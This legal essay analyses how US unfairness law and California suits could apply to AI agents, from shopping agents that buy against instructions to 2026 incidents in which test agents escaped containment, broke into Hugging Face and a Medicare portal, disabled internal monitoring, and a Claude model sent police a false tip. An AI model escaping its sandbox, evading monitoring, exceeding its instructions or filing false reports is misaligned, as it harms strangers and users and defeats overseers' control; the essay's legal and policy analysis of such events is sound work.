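In the FTC's case against Amazon, the unfair practice was billing parents without their informed consent for purchases their children made. The FTC did not have to show that Amazon wanted any particular child to buy anything. The same reasoning could apply when an AI agent makes the purchase, but there are two differences. The parents had not approved any purchase, while an agent's user has usually asked it to buy something. Amazon also did the billing, while an agent's maker may only pass a customer's card details to a shop. The second difference probably matters less, since the Ninth Circuit held Qchex responsible for practices that contributed to a predictable injury.

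### A ticket outside the instructions

Suppose a woman asks a shopping agent to book a refundable flight to Denver for less than $400, and it buys a non-refundable one for $620 on a day when she can't travel.

The FTC would consider the losses of everyone who uses the agent, not just hers. If the agent makes 500,000 bookings a month, and 1% of them violate the user's instructions at an average cost of $300, the total injury is $1.5 million a month, which is clearly substantial.

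She stated her price limit and the kind of ticket she wanted, as a careful person would. The company would point to its terms of service, which make users responsible for whatever the agent buys, and to the man who lost his lawsuit over a credit card fee. But he had ninety days to undo his decision, while she may have only one day. A federal rule has long required airlines to let passengers cancel within 24 hours, or hold a fare for that long, if they book directly at least a week before the flight.

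Whether she can avoid the loss therefore depends on how quickly and accurately the agent reports the purchase. If it immediately tells her what it bought, she can often avoid the loss, and the company has a credible defense. If it tells her two days later, or wrongly describes the ticket as refundable, she has no real chance. Disputing the charge may not work either, because she gave the agent her card. Since 2000, federal law has recognized contracts made by "electronic agents", provided their actions are legally attributable to the person who would be bound. Courts have not settled whether a purchase that breaks the user's instructions meets that condition.

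The benefits a court counts depend on which practice the FTC challenges. People use shopping agents to avoid handling every purchase themselves, so a court that weighed the whole product would probably side with the company. Under the approach Ohlhausen defended in the Apple case, the court would instead compare the agent with a version that asks for confirmation before it buys a non-refundable ticket.

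Suppose confirming a purchase takes ten seconds, the user's time is worth $30 an hour, and asking for confirmation stops two thirds of bad purchases. If the average booking carries an expected loss of $3, asking prevents $2 of harm and costs the user about 8 cents, so the company should lose. But if the agent is ordering $3 coffees with the same error rate, and a wrong order wastes the whole $3, asking prevents only 2 cents of harm for the same 8 cents. Requiring confirmation for everything would make the agent worse for its users and might train them to approve purchases without looking.

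The company might offer to ask for the user's approval only when a purchase departs from their instructions. A separate, simple check on price and refund terms would be more reliable, because an agent that has misread an instruction will often fail to detect that a purchase violates it.

The user's own choices can also make the loss avoidable. If she turned off confirmations after a clear warning about non-refundable purchases, she accepted a risk she understood, and the FTC would have a weak case. A warning deep in the terms would not have this effect, just as Amazon's fine print did not for parents. If a fraudulent website tricked the agent into buying, the company could not avoid liability simply by blaming the criminals, for the reason the Third Circuit gave in Wyndham.

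### Agents that reached strangers

The incidents that made agents a political issue in 2026 did not involve customers. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents took part, apparently to learn how their evaluation was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later.

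An OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

In July, a Claude model made by Anthropic sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026).

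These look like obvious wrongs, but each raises the question of who the injured *consumers* are. Hugging Face is a business, and it was not buying anything from OpenAI. Neither fact rules out an unfairness claim. In a 2008 case about leases sold to small businesses and nonprofits, a federal court in Illinois rejected the argument that the FTC Act protects only individuals. Qchex's victims included Goldman Sachs, and most had never used the site.

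Still, the FTC would do better to focus on the people who rely on Hugging Face. If the break-in exposed their private files or deprived them of the service, they suffered the kind of injury the agency has pursued in data security cases. If it did neither, the injury is mainly what Hugging Face spent on investigating and repairing its systems. That is a real financial loss, but a court might think a technology company should recover it in its own lawsuit.

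The Medicare breach has clearer potential victims, namely the patients, whose health records are among the most sensitive data the FTC deals with. It matters little that they are Australian, because since 2006 the FTC Act has covered unfair practices in foreign commerce if important conduct took place in the United States, and it allows compensation for foreign victims. The difficulty is proving injury, since the patients probably suffered none if the agent gained entry but read nothing private.

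The Philadelphia tip is the weakest case because it only wasted a little police time. But an agent could cause serious injury with a similar tip. If the tip named an innocent man and detectives questioned or arrested him, he would suffer something like what Rite Aid's shoppers did. He would have had no earlier dealings with the company and no way to prevent the harm.

### Testing as commerce, and an incident as a practice

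A company is unlikely to succeed in arguing that an internal experiment is not trade. In 1975 Congress widened Section 5 from practices "in commerce" to practices "in or affecting commerce", so it covers activity inside a company if that activity has effects across state lines. The network in the Wyndham case was also internal. OpenAI tests models to sell products built on them, and an attack on another company's servers affects commerce even if OpenAI sells nothing at the time.

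A single incident is harder for the FTC to act on. One event can violate the statute, which forbids an unfair "act" as well as an unfair practice. But the agency may bring a case before its own judges only if doing so is in the public interest. In 1929 the Supreme Court dismissed an FTC case about two rival window-shade shops because it was essentially a private dispute. In federal court the FTC can seek an injunction only if it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and the Third Circuit held in 2019 that conduct that ended long ago does not meet that condition.

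These rules fit a continuing way of running tests much better than a single break-in that ended in July, which is another reason to describe the practice as the missing safeguards. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company alerted more than 100 organizations to unauthorized activity. These figures also help show that further injury is likely. Before the first break-in, the FTC would have had to argue from warning signs, but now it could cite dozens of incidents.

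Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that people will come to see attacks by agents as foreseeable and expect any company using advanced agents to have reasonable protections. That seems right, and the change will affect more than AI labs. For example, a bank that deploys an agent in 2027 will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent leaving its assigned task.

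### The value of dangerous tests

Outsiders such as Hugging Face could not have avoided these injuries, because they had no way to opt out of OpenAI's experiments. The dispute would therefore be over whether the benefits of the experiments outweighed the injuries. Tests of dangerous abilities have large benefits, because it is much better for a developer to learn what a model can do before selling it than after. The FTC could even argue in another case that releasing a model without such tests is unfair, so it would be perverse if the same law made the tests too risky to run.

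Comparing a contained test with an uncontained one resolves the problem. If the agents cannot reach other people's computers, the developer still learns most of what it needs and the public loses nothing. In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). That suggests the safeguard is practical, at least for a while.

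An agent that will work on the open internet may behave differently in a sealed copy of it, so containment can hide the problems that testing is meant to find. A court should take that drawback into account. But the developer could start with a sealed environment and allow limited internet access later, with someone watching and able to stop the test. The FTC's case is strongest if the developer took neither step.

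### The FTC investigation and the gap in hacking law

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since the summer over potential risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Ruberry (2026) called the investigation the first major regulatory action in the United States since reports of the agent incidents (*US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

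The inquiry also covers METR, according to Zweifel-Keegan, and reportedly concerns safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents left their test environments. In October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Neither the inquiry nor the demand for testimony is an accusation, and METR's inclusion does not necessarily mean that the FTC suspects it of anything, because the agency can demand information from a nonprofit that it would have no power to charge.

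The FTC could rely on deception instead of unfairness. If a company falsely told customers that it kept its tests contained and monitored, the agency could challenge the statement without weighing the test's benefits. Deception would be simpler to prove, but it would protect customers who were misled rather than third parties who were harmed. Hugging Face's injury did not come from believing OpenAI's safety promises. A company that made no promises could run the same test without facing a deception charge.

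Hacking law may not fit agents' actions either. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee around the same time that these actions are not independent of the companies that create the agents. But according to Zweifel-Keegan, he warned that the civil and criminal laws against hacking are poorly equipped to deal with them. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. Even its provisions on reckless or accidental damage require intentional access.

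A company that meant its agents to stay inside a test environment did not intend the break-in, and a prosecutor cannot charge the software, because it is not a person. Section 45(n) does not require intent. If Ohm is right, the unfairness test may be one of the few federal laws under which a company could be held responsible for a break-in that it did not intend but should have prevented. The FTC would still have to show injury to consumers, which a prosecutor in an ordinary hacking case would not have to do.

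### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, acted without waiting for the federal inquiry. In August he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and in late September he served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco.

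Bonta agrees with Ferguson about tools. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he told reporters (quoted in Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). But his case rests on the second description of the wrong. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape, without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company deliberately left out or removed safeguards that its public models have, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

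The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Bonta does not specify in his opening allegations which of these terms covers which conduct. Much of what he describes is deception, since he alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and robust monitoring that it did not have. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company never implemented the continuous monitoring called for in its own safety framework.

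The testing is harder to classify. Endangering strangers is not a misleading statement, so the testing has to be either unfair or a violation of some other law, possibly nuisance law. Either way, Bonta doesn't have to satisfy section 45(n), because California courts use their own definitions of "unfair". Bonta could therefore win without the court deciding whether the FTC could have won the same case.

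Florida has been more explicit in a separate suit over ChatGPT's effects on its users. OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* lists separate counts for unfair and immoral practices, unconscionable practices, deceptive practices and public nuisance. But that case is about a product people chose to use, and much of it concerns children, so it will offer little guidance on injuries to strangers.

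Public nuisance is an old claim for harm to a whole community, such as a polluted river or a blocked road. In California the interference with the public must be substantial and unreasonable, which involves weighing the harm against the usefulness of the conduct. These requirements resemble two parts of the unfairness test, but the state does not have to identify injured consumers or show that they could not have protected themselves. It can also ask a court to order the company to remove the hazard, a remedy called abatement.

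A public nuisance claim is attractive for a risk that could affect anyone with a computer, but such claims have a mixed record against companies. California counties won against former makers of lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend that state's nuisance law to a company's marketing of opioids. A nuisance is also normally a continuing condition, and the Hugging Face attack is over. Bonta answers this by treating OpenAI's testing program as a continuing threat to every computer on the internet. How well that works will depend on how much OpenAI has changed since July.

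In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri says the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. He also says OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Being singled out is a weak defense to a charge of unfairness. In *American Financial Services*, the lenders all used much the same harsh terms, which made the terms harder for borrowers to avoid. But Pusateri's point has some merit on safeguards. If no laboratory knows of a method for keeping its agents under control, the state can't fault OpenAI for not using one.

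A group of nonprofits accepts that conclusion. In November it sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California law, arguing that the companies have "no reliable method to control their AI systems" and must be stopped (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Under the federal test, this case would be much harder to win than Bonta's. If there is no safeguard to add, a court has to weigh the harm against all the benefits of advanced AI development for consumers. In Bonta's case, the court only has to compare careful testing with careless testing. Bonta himself praises AI's potential in medicine, science and defense against cyberattacks in his complaint.

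The two descriptions of the wrong also lead to very different penalties. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices, and he is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the decision to test without proper containment is the single violation, each defendant would owe only $2,500, a trivial sum. If each of the 80 losses of control is a violation, each would owe $200,000. The complaint also counts roughly 17,600 actions by the agents during the attack, according to Headwaters Wire, and counting each of those as a violation would bring the penalty to $44 million per defendant. This last method would base the penalty on how fast OpenAI's software works, which has little to do with how careless the company was.

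### Whether lawsuits discourage disclosure

Companies have a serious objection to all of this, which is that developers may decide it is safer to disclose less. Much of what the public knows about these incidents came from the companies themselves. In September OpenAI pledged to disclose safety incidents within six to twelve days (The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures*, 2026). Two months later, California's complaint cited the company's own admissions against it, including the 80 losses of control and, as Boone reports, a disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

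A company's incentive to hide an incident depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose admitting an incident leads to a $10 million penalty, and a hidden incident has a 20% chance of being discovered. Hiding it is then cheaper on average unless the penalty for concealment is above $50 million. Concealment is risky when agents break into another company, because that company may notice, as Hugging Face did. It is much safer when nobody outside is affected. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems, which outsiders would have had little chance of discovering.

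Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential program have usually avoided a penalty for it, although the program excludes accidents and crimes. Reporting does not remove a pilot's liability for damage to someone else's property. A similar rule for AI could waive penalties for near misses that a company reports quickly, while leaving it liable for injuries to other people.

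Complete immunity would go too far, because a company could then avoid responsibility for the harm it causes by disclosing it. Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what to disclose. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to describe all the incidents it knows about and of answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI calls its efforts transparent. No court has decided who is right, but the dispute is a reason not to rely on voluntary reports alone.

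A legal duty to report incidents would help, because companies could no longer avoid trouble by staying silent. California's 2025 law on advanced AI contains such a duty, but as passed it covered a loss of control mainly where someone died or was physically injured, which would leave out most of the 2026 incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

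Enforcers can also reduce the problem through their choice of which practice to challenge. If they treat each harmful act by an agent as a separate violation, every incident a company finds and reports increases its penalty, which discourages it from looking. If they instead treat the failure to contain and monitor agents as the violation, a company that finds its own incidents and fixes the cause has evidence in its favor, while one that learns about a two-day attack from the victim will struggle to show that its monitoring was adequate.

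## Harms spread across society

Unlike the break-ins of 2026, which had victims an investigator could name, such as Hugging Face, many of the harms people fear from AI are diffuse. They are spread over so many people or causes that no one victim or act accounts for much of the harm. A company might take two dollars from each of several million users, hundreds of companies might together wear down people's trust in what they read online, or one company might run a small risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone. Section 45(n) treats these three cases very differently.

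### Orkin's termite contracts

Small losses to many people are easy to assess because the FTC can add them up. The leading example is the case over fee increases by Orkin, a pest control company, which also produced the usual definition of avoidable harm. From 1966 to 1975, Orkin sold "lifetime" termite guarantees that customers could renew each year for a fixed fee. In early 1980, its president wrote a memo listing the pros and cons of raising the fee. The only pro was about $2.3 million in extra income. The cons included lawsuits and the chance that longer-serving employees would feel that "we are going back on our word".

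That August, Orkin began telling about 207,000 customers that their fees would rise by 40% or to $25, whichever was greater. Four years later, more than 42,000 of them had cancelled, about 21,500 had their old fee back, and roughly 142,900 were paying more. Through 1984 the increase brought in $7,515,674, or about $36 for each customer who got a notice. That is about $8 a year, though Beales puts it at about $7. Even counting only the customers still paying in 1984, the increase comes to about $12 a year each, too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

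In *Orkin Exterminating Company, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1988), Judge Thomas Clark upheld the FTC's finding of substantial injury because the company had collected more than $7 million that its customers did not owe. He cited the 1929 opinion in the case of the window-shade shops, in which Justice Louis Brandeis explained when the FTC should act, including when a loss is serious in total but too small for any one victim to sue over.

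When Orkin asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, it warned that any business with a standard contract could now face severe federal penalties for any breach. The Justice Department replied in a December 1988 brief, *Orkin Exterminating Company, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, that the precedent was limited by its facts. Orkin had broken its contracts with a huge number of customers, at a cost of millions of dollars, and most of them could do nothing about it. The Court declined to hear the case.

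### A bill that is two dollars too high

Suppose a fault in an AI company's billing software overcharges five million subscribers by two dollars each. The total is $10 million, more than Orkin collected in over four years. A one-time overcharge of two dollars each would match Orkin's total with about 3.8 million subscribers. If the fault recurred every month for a year, about 313,000 subscribers would be enough.

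Subscribers who pay a flat $20 can see if the company charges them $22, but those who pay by usage can't detect an overcharge because they have no independent count of how much text the model processed. Even someone who notices a $2 overcharge has little reason to complain. If disputing it takes ten minutes and her time is worth $30 an hour, she uses $5 worth of time to recover $2.

Orkin's "accommodation program" restored the old fee for some customers who complained, but Orkin did not tell the others that they could ask. Clark agreed with the FTC that this gave customers no real opportunity to limit their losses. The same would be true of an AI company that refunds only the people who write in. If the company finds the fault itself and promptly repays everyone, little injury remains.

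The company could not defend itself by saying that the overcharge was an accident. Orkin had raised its fees on legal advice, and Clark held that this made no difference. The company could not point to benefits either, since nobody gains from a mistaken charge, just as Orkin's customers got no better service for the higher fee. If the FTC challenged the lack of a billing audit instead, the cost of the audit would count, but $300,000 a year is far less than $10 million.

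A start-up with 10,000 subscribers would have overcharged them only $20,000 in total. Beales argues that even a modest total can be substantial if it is large compared with the benefits. That reading makes the first part of the test largely repeat the third, and the FTC would rarely pursue such a case anyway.

### When no single company did it

The same two-dollar loss could come from the electricity bill. Suppose AI data centers push up demand for power, and every household in a region pays two dollars more a month. No single company's practice caused the loss, since dozens of companies built the data centers and a state commission approved the rates. If one company had stayed away, bills would have been a few cents lower, or another company might have taken the site.

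Lost trust in online information is harder still to assess, because the damage may not build up evenly. Suppose fifty companies publish machine-written pages to earn advertising money, and 100 million people each spend an extra minute a week looking for something reliable. Together, those people lose almost 87 million hours a year. If each company caused an equal share, each would be responsible for about 1.7 million hours, which a court might well call substantial if it accepts lost time of this kind. But readers might have become suspicious after the first ten companies, so that the other forty made no difference. Each of the fifty could then truthfully say that removing it alone would save readers no time.

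Courts have sometimes helped victims who can't tell which company hurt them. The drug DES caused cancer in some daughters of women who took it, and in 1980 the California Supreme Court allowed daughters to seek damages from its makers in proportion to their market shares. But each daughter's illness came from a pill that one of those makers had sold, just as every bad check in the Qchex case had come through one website. A reader who trusts the news a little less than she did five years ago usually can't trace the change to any company's pages.

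The FTC could avoid part of this problem by writing a rule instead of suing one company. Beales describes how, when it banned harsh loan terms in 1984, it relied on evidence of how widespread the injury was across the credit market and did not have to match lenders to borrowers. It could in principle write a similar rule for machine-written pages, perhaps requiring a label, but it would still have to show that the injury was to *consumers*.

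### Citizens and workers

The test for unfair practices in the U.S. Code covers only "injury to consumers". A shopper who buys a bad blender because of a fake review is injured as a consumer. But if she votes for a candidate because of a fake news story, she is injured as a citizen, and if a company replaces her with an AI system, she is injured as a worker.

The word "consumer" would add nothing to the law if the FTC could treat any injury to a person as an injury to a consumer because everybody buys things. Courts have interpreted the word broadly, and most of Qchex's victims had never used the site. But those victims lost money from their bank accounts, a loss that consumer law has always covered. Herrine, who reads the FTC's power broadly, begins with the interests at stake in consumer markets, such as safety, quality and informed choice. Keeping one's job and living under a fairly elected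 government are different kinds of interests.

The FTC has protected workers when a company treated them somewhat like customers. In 2021 Amazon agreed to pay $61.7 million to settle charges that it had kept tips meant for drivers who delivered parcels in their own cars. Amazon had recruited those drivers with promises about their pay, so the case was about deception and gives no support to a driver who loses work to a self-driving van.

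Before 1994 the FTC could also reach harms like these through public policy. In a footnote to the 1980 statement, the FTC wrote that cases based on public policy could properly cover a wider range of injuries than those caused by impaired consumer choice, because a legislature had already decided that the conduct was harmful. In one example, a company had sold its goods through a kind of lottery, against state policies on gambling, and the FTC did not have to show that buyers had chosen badly.

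Congress barred the FTC from using public policy as a primary basis for finding a practice unfair. Beales thinks the limit was meant to keep the agency from making "essentially political choices" about which policies to pursue. The FTC therefore can't argue that an AI product is unfair because it weakens democracy or raises unemployment, even if many laws favor free elections and full employment. It can use those laws only to support other evidence that consumers were hurt.

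Much of the current policy on AI would be weak evidence of whether a practice is unfair. Under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, an established policy must be both formal and widely shared, so one state's law, such as California's 2025 law on advanced AI, would not be enough by itself. The White House's AI Action Plan would also do little to help a company defend a practice, because it is not a statute. A federal law that clearly permitted the practice would help more, because the FTC said that such a policy would make it reconsider whether the practice does net harm.

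### The aerosol petition

In 1977 the FTC turned down a petition from Action on Smoking and Health, an anti-smoking group, for a rule requiring fuller disclosure of the propellants in aerosol cans. Three years earlier, scientists had warned that fluorocarbons, a common propellant, could destroy the ozone layer. One squirt of deodorant did no measurable damage, and many of the people at risk had never bought a can. The FTC often requires disclosures of this kind, but it denied the petition on the ground that scientific and legislative bodies with more suitable expertise or jurisdiction were already studying the question.

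The decision turned out well. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration banned most uses of fluorocarbons in aerosols, which protected the ozone layer far more than a label would have.

This refusal is a limited precedent for a company that wants the FTC to stay out of AI. The FTC mentioned it in 1980 to illustrate when it would not act on public policy alone. In a separate footnote, it added that it might leave a health or safety matter to another agency with primary jurisdiction. Neither passage requires the FTC to refrain from acting when no other agency is responsible and it can prove that a practice injures consumers.

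That second condition matters for AI because no federal agency has the authority over AI models that the EPA has over air pollution. The closest equivalent is President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the force announced a mandate in October for AI companies to report and remedy incidents immediately.

Ferguson has taken a position much like the one in the aerosol case. He told lawmakers in April that the FTC would use its existing powers against AI-related fraud and deceptive claims about AI, but should not become the technology's overall regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). This position is sensible for questions such as how many jobs AI should replace, but less convincing for a company's careless testing, since the FTC has pursued careless data security for twenty years without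 becoming a general regulator of computing.

### The case for treating catastrophic risk as unfair

Nobody has yet won an unfairness case over a risk of catastrophe. The argument for one needs four premises:

1. A grave enough risk counts as likely substantial injury, even if the disaster itself is improbable.
2. Bystanders cannot reasonably avoid it.
3. Benefits to consumers and competition do not outweigh it.
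4. Congress gave the FTC the power to make this decision.

If all four are true, it is unfair to develop or release a dangerous model without better safeguards.

The first premise raises the unresolved dispute from LabMD over whether "likely" can cover an improbable injury. Catastrophic harm is the hardest case for the FTC because it depends on one event that may well never happen.

The probability is also in dispute. Some researchers put the chance that AI causes a global disaster at well over one in ten, and others consider it negligible. There is no accident record to settle the matter, as there was for the tractors. Multiplying a guess by an enormous loss can justify almost anything. If a disaster would kill all 330 million Americans, and each death counts as a $10 million loss, a one-in-a-billion chance of it is an expected loss of $3.3 million. Someone could claim a chance that small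 for any ordinary product, such as a toaster, and a court could not order a recall on that basis.

The FTC would therefore need evidence that the danger is real, and some of that evidence comes from the industry. The California Department of Justice quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see "a meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". According to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that unless the industry slowed down, AI might within six to twelve months be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Such warnings help prove that companies foresaw the danger. But "a meaningful risk" gives no specific probability, and Amodei was describing what AI might be able to do rather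 than what it will probably do.

The FTC can require safeguards that reduce the risk of a catastrophe without proving that the catastrophe is likely. AI agents that escape a test and break into other companies' servers cause smaller injuries, and after dozens of such incidents, more are likely by any definition. If better containment would prevent these break-ins and also reduce the risk of something far worse, the FTC can require it by proving only the break-ins. This doesn't work for a danger that gives no warning, such as a model that behaves well until its first serious failure.

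### Whether anyone can avoid it

The second premise is the strongest. A person can refuse to buy a risky product, but refusing to use a chatbot doesn't protect her from an AI system that shuts down the power grid. Even a paying customer can't reduce the danger by cancelling, because one subscription doesn't change what the company builds. So Beales's comparison with fast cars and fast food, which he would leave to informed buyers, doesn't apply to bystanders.

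People can protect themselves from some attacks by updating their software and keeping backups, as the company might argue. But Boone reports that OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, so no update was available to stop them. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office objects more broadly that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments.

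A risk is not reasonably avoidable under the statute just because citizens can vote for stricter laws. The statute refers to what is reasonably avoidable "by consumers themselves", and no consumer can pass a law alone. If voting counted as a way to avoid injury, every injury in a democracy would be avoidable.

### Very large benefits

The third premise is more doubtful than it looks. The FTC can ignore the fortunes that investors hope to make, but it has to count the benefits that companies promise to the public, which are also enormous. Suppose advanced AI is worth $1,000 a year to each of 330 million Americans, and better medicine saves another 100,000 lives a year. At $10 million a life, a value in the range federal agencies use, the benefits come to $1.33 trillion a year.

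Against them stands a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country, a loss of $3.3 quadrillion on the same assumptions. The FTC could justify giving up a year of these benefits only if that reduced the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 2,500. Cheaper measures have a much lower threshold:

| Measure | Cost to consumers | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Give up the benefits for a year | $1.33 trillion | 1 in 2,500 |
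| Give them up for a month | $111 billion | 1 in 30,000 |
| Pay for better containment | $1 billion | 1 in 3.3 million |

As in the Apple case, the FTC does best to challenge a missing safeguard and leave the rest of the product alone. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely can still think it is worth spending $1 billion on containment. But the figures are only as reliable as their assumptions, and nobody can measure a change in risk of 1 in 3.3 million, so a judge would have to rely on engineers' reasons for thinking a safeguard works.

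The company can also argue that its rivals will build the same model anyway, so making it stop would deprive consumers of a competitor without removing the danger. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar excuse from Qchex, which had argued that thieves could have hurt the same people by other means, but Qchex's victims had already lost money through its site. When the FTC is trying to prevent a future disaster, what rivals will do affects how much good an order can achieve, so a court should hear the argument. It is a good reason not to make one company stop, but a poor one for letting that company test carelessly, because a rival's carelessness does not make its own any safer.

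### The major-questions doctrine

Even if the first three premises hold, a court may decide that Congress never meant the FTC to settle such a question. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the EPA relied on a general phrase in the Clean Air Act, "best system of emission reduction", to justify a plan that would have moved much of the country's electricity generation away from coal. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the phrase was not enough to authorize the plan.

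The Court applies the major-questions doctrine when an agency claims power over an issue of "vast economic and political significance" without clear authorization from Congress (Congressional Research Service, 2022). FindLaw cites the plan's effects on the national grid, which involved jobs and billions of dollars. An order to halt the development of advanced AI would be at least as significant. Judge Barker had already used similar reasoning to stop the CFPB from treating discrimination as unfair. Selbst and Barocas list the doctrine among the outside challenges to the FTC's authority over AI.

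The FTC would reply that Congress deliberately chose general words for Section 5, and that the three conditions it added in 1994 already limit the power. That reply helps, but the Clean Air Act's phrase was general too, and the doctrine exists to stop agencies from finding vast powers in general words. Ferguson's remark to lawmakers could also hurt a future case. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco, partly because the agency had said for decades that it lacked the power. A company's lawyers would quote Ferguson in the same way, although his statement was milder, since he said what the FTC should not do rather than what it lacks the power to do.

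The FTC's best answer is to seek narrower orders. The Third Circuit let it apply Section 5 to a hotel company's computer security even though the statute doesn't mention hacking. An order requiring one company to contain its tests is closer to that case than to the plan for the national power grid in *West Virginia v. EPA*. It is unclear how broad an order can be before it requires a new law. A Cato Institute essay on *West Virginia* criticizes the Court for giving lower courts little guidance beyond a warning against pouring "new wine out of old bottles". A license requirement for every advanced model, or an industry-wide pause, would probably need a new law.

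### Mass job loss

Losing a job is a serious financial injury, and a worker whose whole occupation is disappearing can hardly avoid it. But she is injured as a worker rather than as a consumer, and the injury comes as much from her employer's decision to use the software as from the company that made it.

The third part of the test is an obstacle too. Suppose an AI system replaces 100,000 call center workers, who each lose $20,000 in wages before they find other work. Their total loss is $2 billion. If the savings reduce prices by $10 a year for 250 million people, consumers gain $2.5 billion in the first year. The balance would be different if the employers kept all the savings as profit, but then the FTC would be asking a court to ban the system because employers who bought it did not cut their prices.

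The unfairness test therefore does not cover mass job loss, and it is hard to see how it could without also covering other labor-saving tools, such as tractors and spreadsheets. In a competitive economy, people regularly lose their jobs when someone finds a cheaper way to do the work. Whether to slow that down, or to tax the winners and support the losers, is a political choice that Beales would leave to Congress, and he is surely right about this. The FTC could still act against narrower wrongs, such as a company selling displaced workers a worthless course with false promises of a job in AI.

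### AI-generated misinformation

Whether misinformation counts as an unfair practice depends on what readers lose. People who buy a useless cancer treatment because of a false article lose money and perhaps their lives, and the FTC has fought that kind of fraud for decades. Fake reviews belong in the same category. A false story about a candidate causes its readers no loss that consumer law recognizes, and the First Amendment strongly protects political speech. Nor can anyone say how much each company contributed to a general loss of trust. The unfairness test therefore covers commercial falsehoods that lead to losses, but not most of what worries people about AI and democracy.

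In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on one part of the problem, but based it on the legal test for deception rather than unfairness. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency would pursue companies that distort their systems' answers to serve undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones, instead of giving users what they ask for or reasonably expect. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) reports the FTC's claim that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time.

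That figure would also be useful in an unfairness case, but it shows only that people do not check the answers. The FTC would have to prove that they could not reasonably be expected to. The argument is fairly good, since an assistant is of little use if people have to check every answer.

The proposal's weakness is its standard of accuracy. The digital rights group EFF (2026) calls matching consumer expectations an "ill-defined" measure. It points out that a model with only its initial training is unsuited to many useful tasks, so developers have to shape its behavior afterwards. If all such shaping could count as distortion, the FTC would be deciding which answers about contested subjects are neutral. The proposal also covers only what a chatbot tells its own users, so it would do nothing about fifty other companies filling the internet with machine-written pages.

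### Loss of control over an advanced model

Loss of control is the best candidate of the three because it has already happened on a small scale and the FTC can trace each incident to one company. The FTC has a good case against careless testing if it can show that people who rely on the affected services were hurt or probably will be. Curi reports that the FTC's October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic were each more than 50 pages long and asked about security incidents and safeguards, which is the right evidence for such a case.

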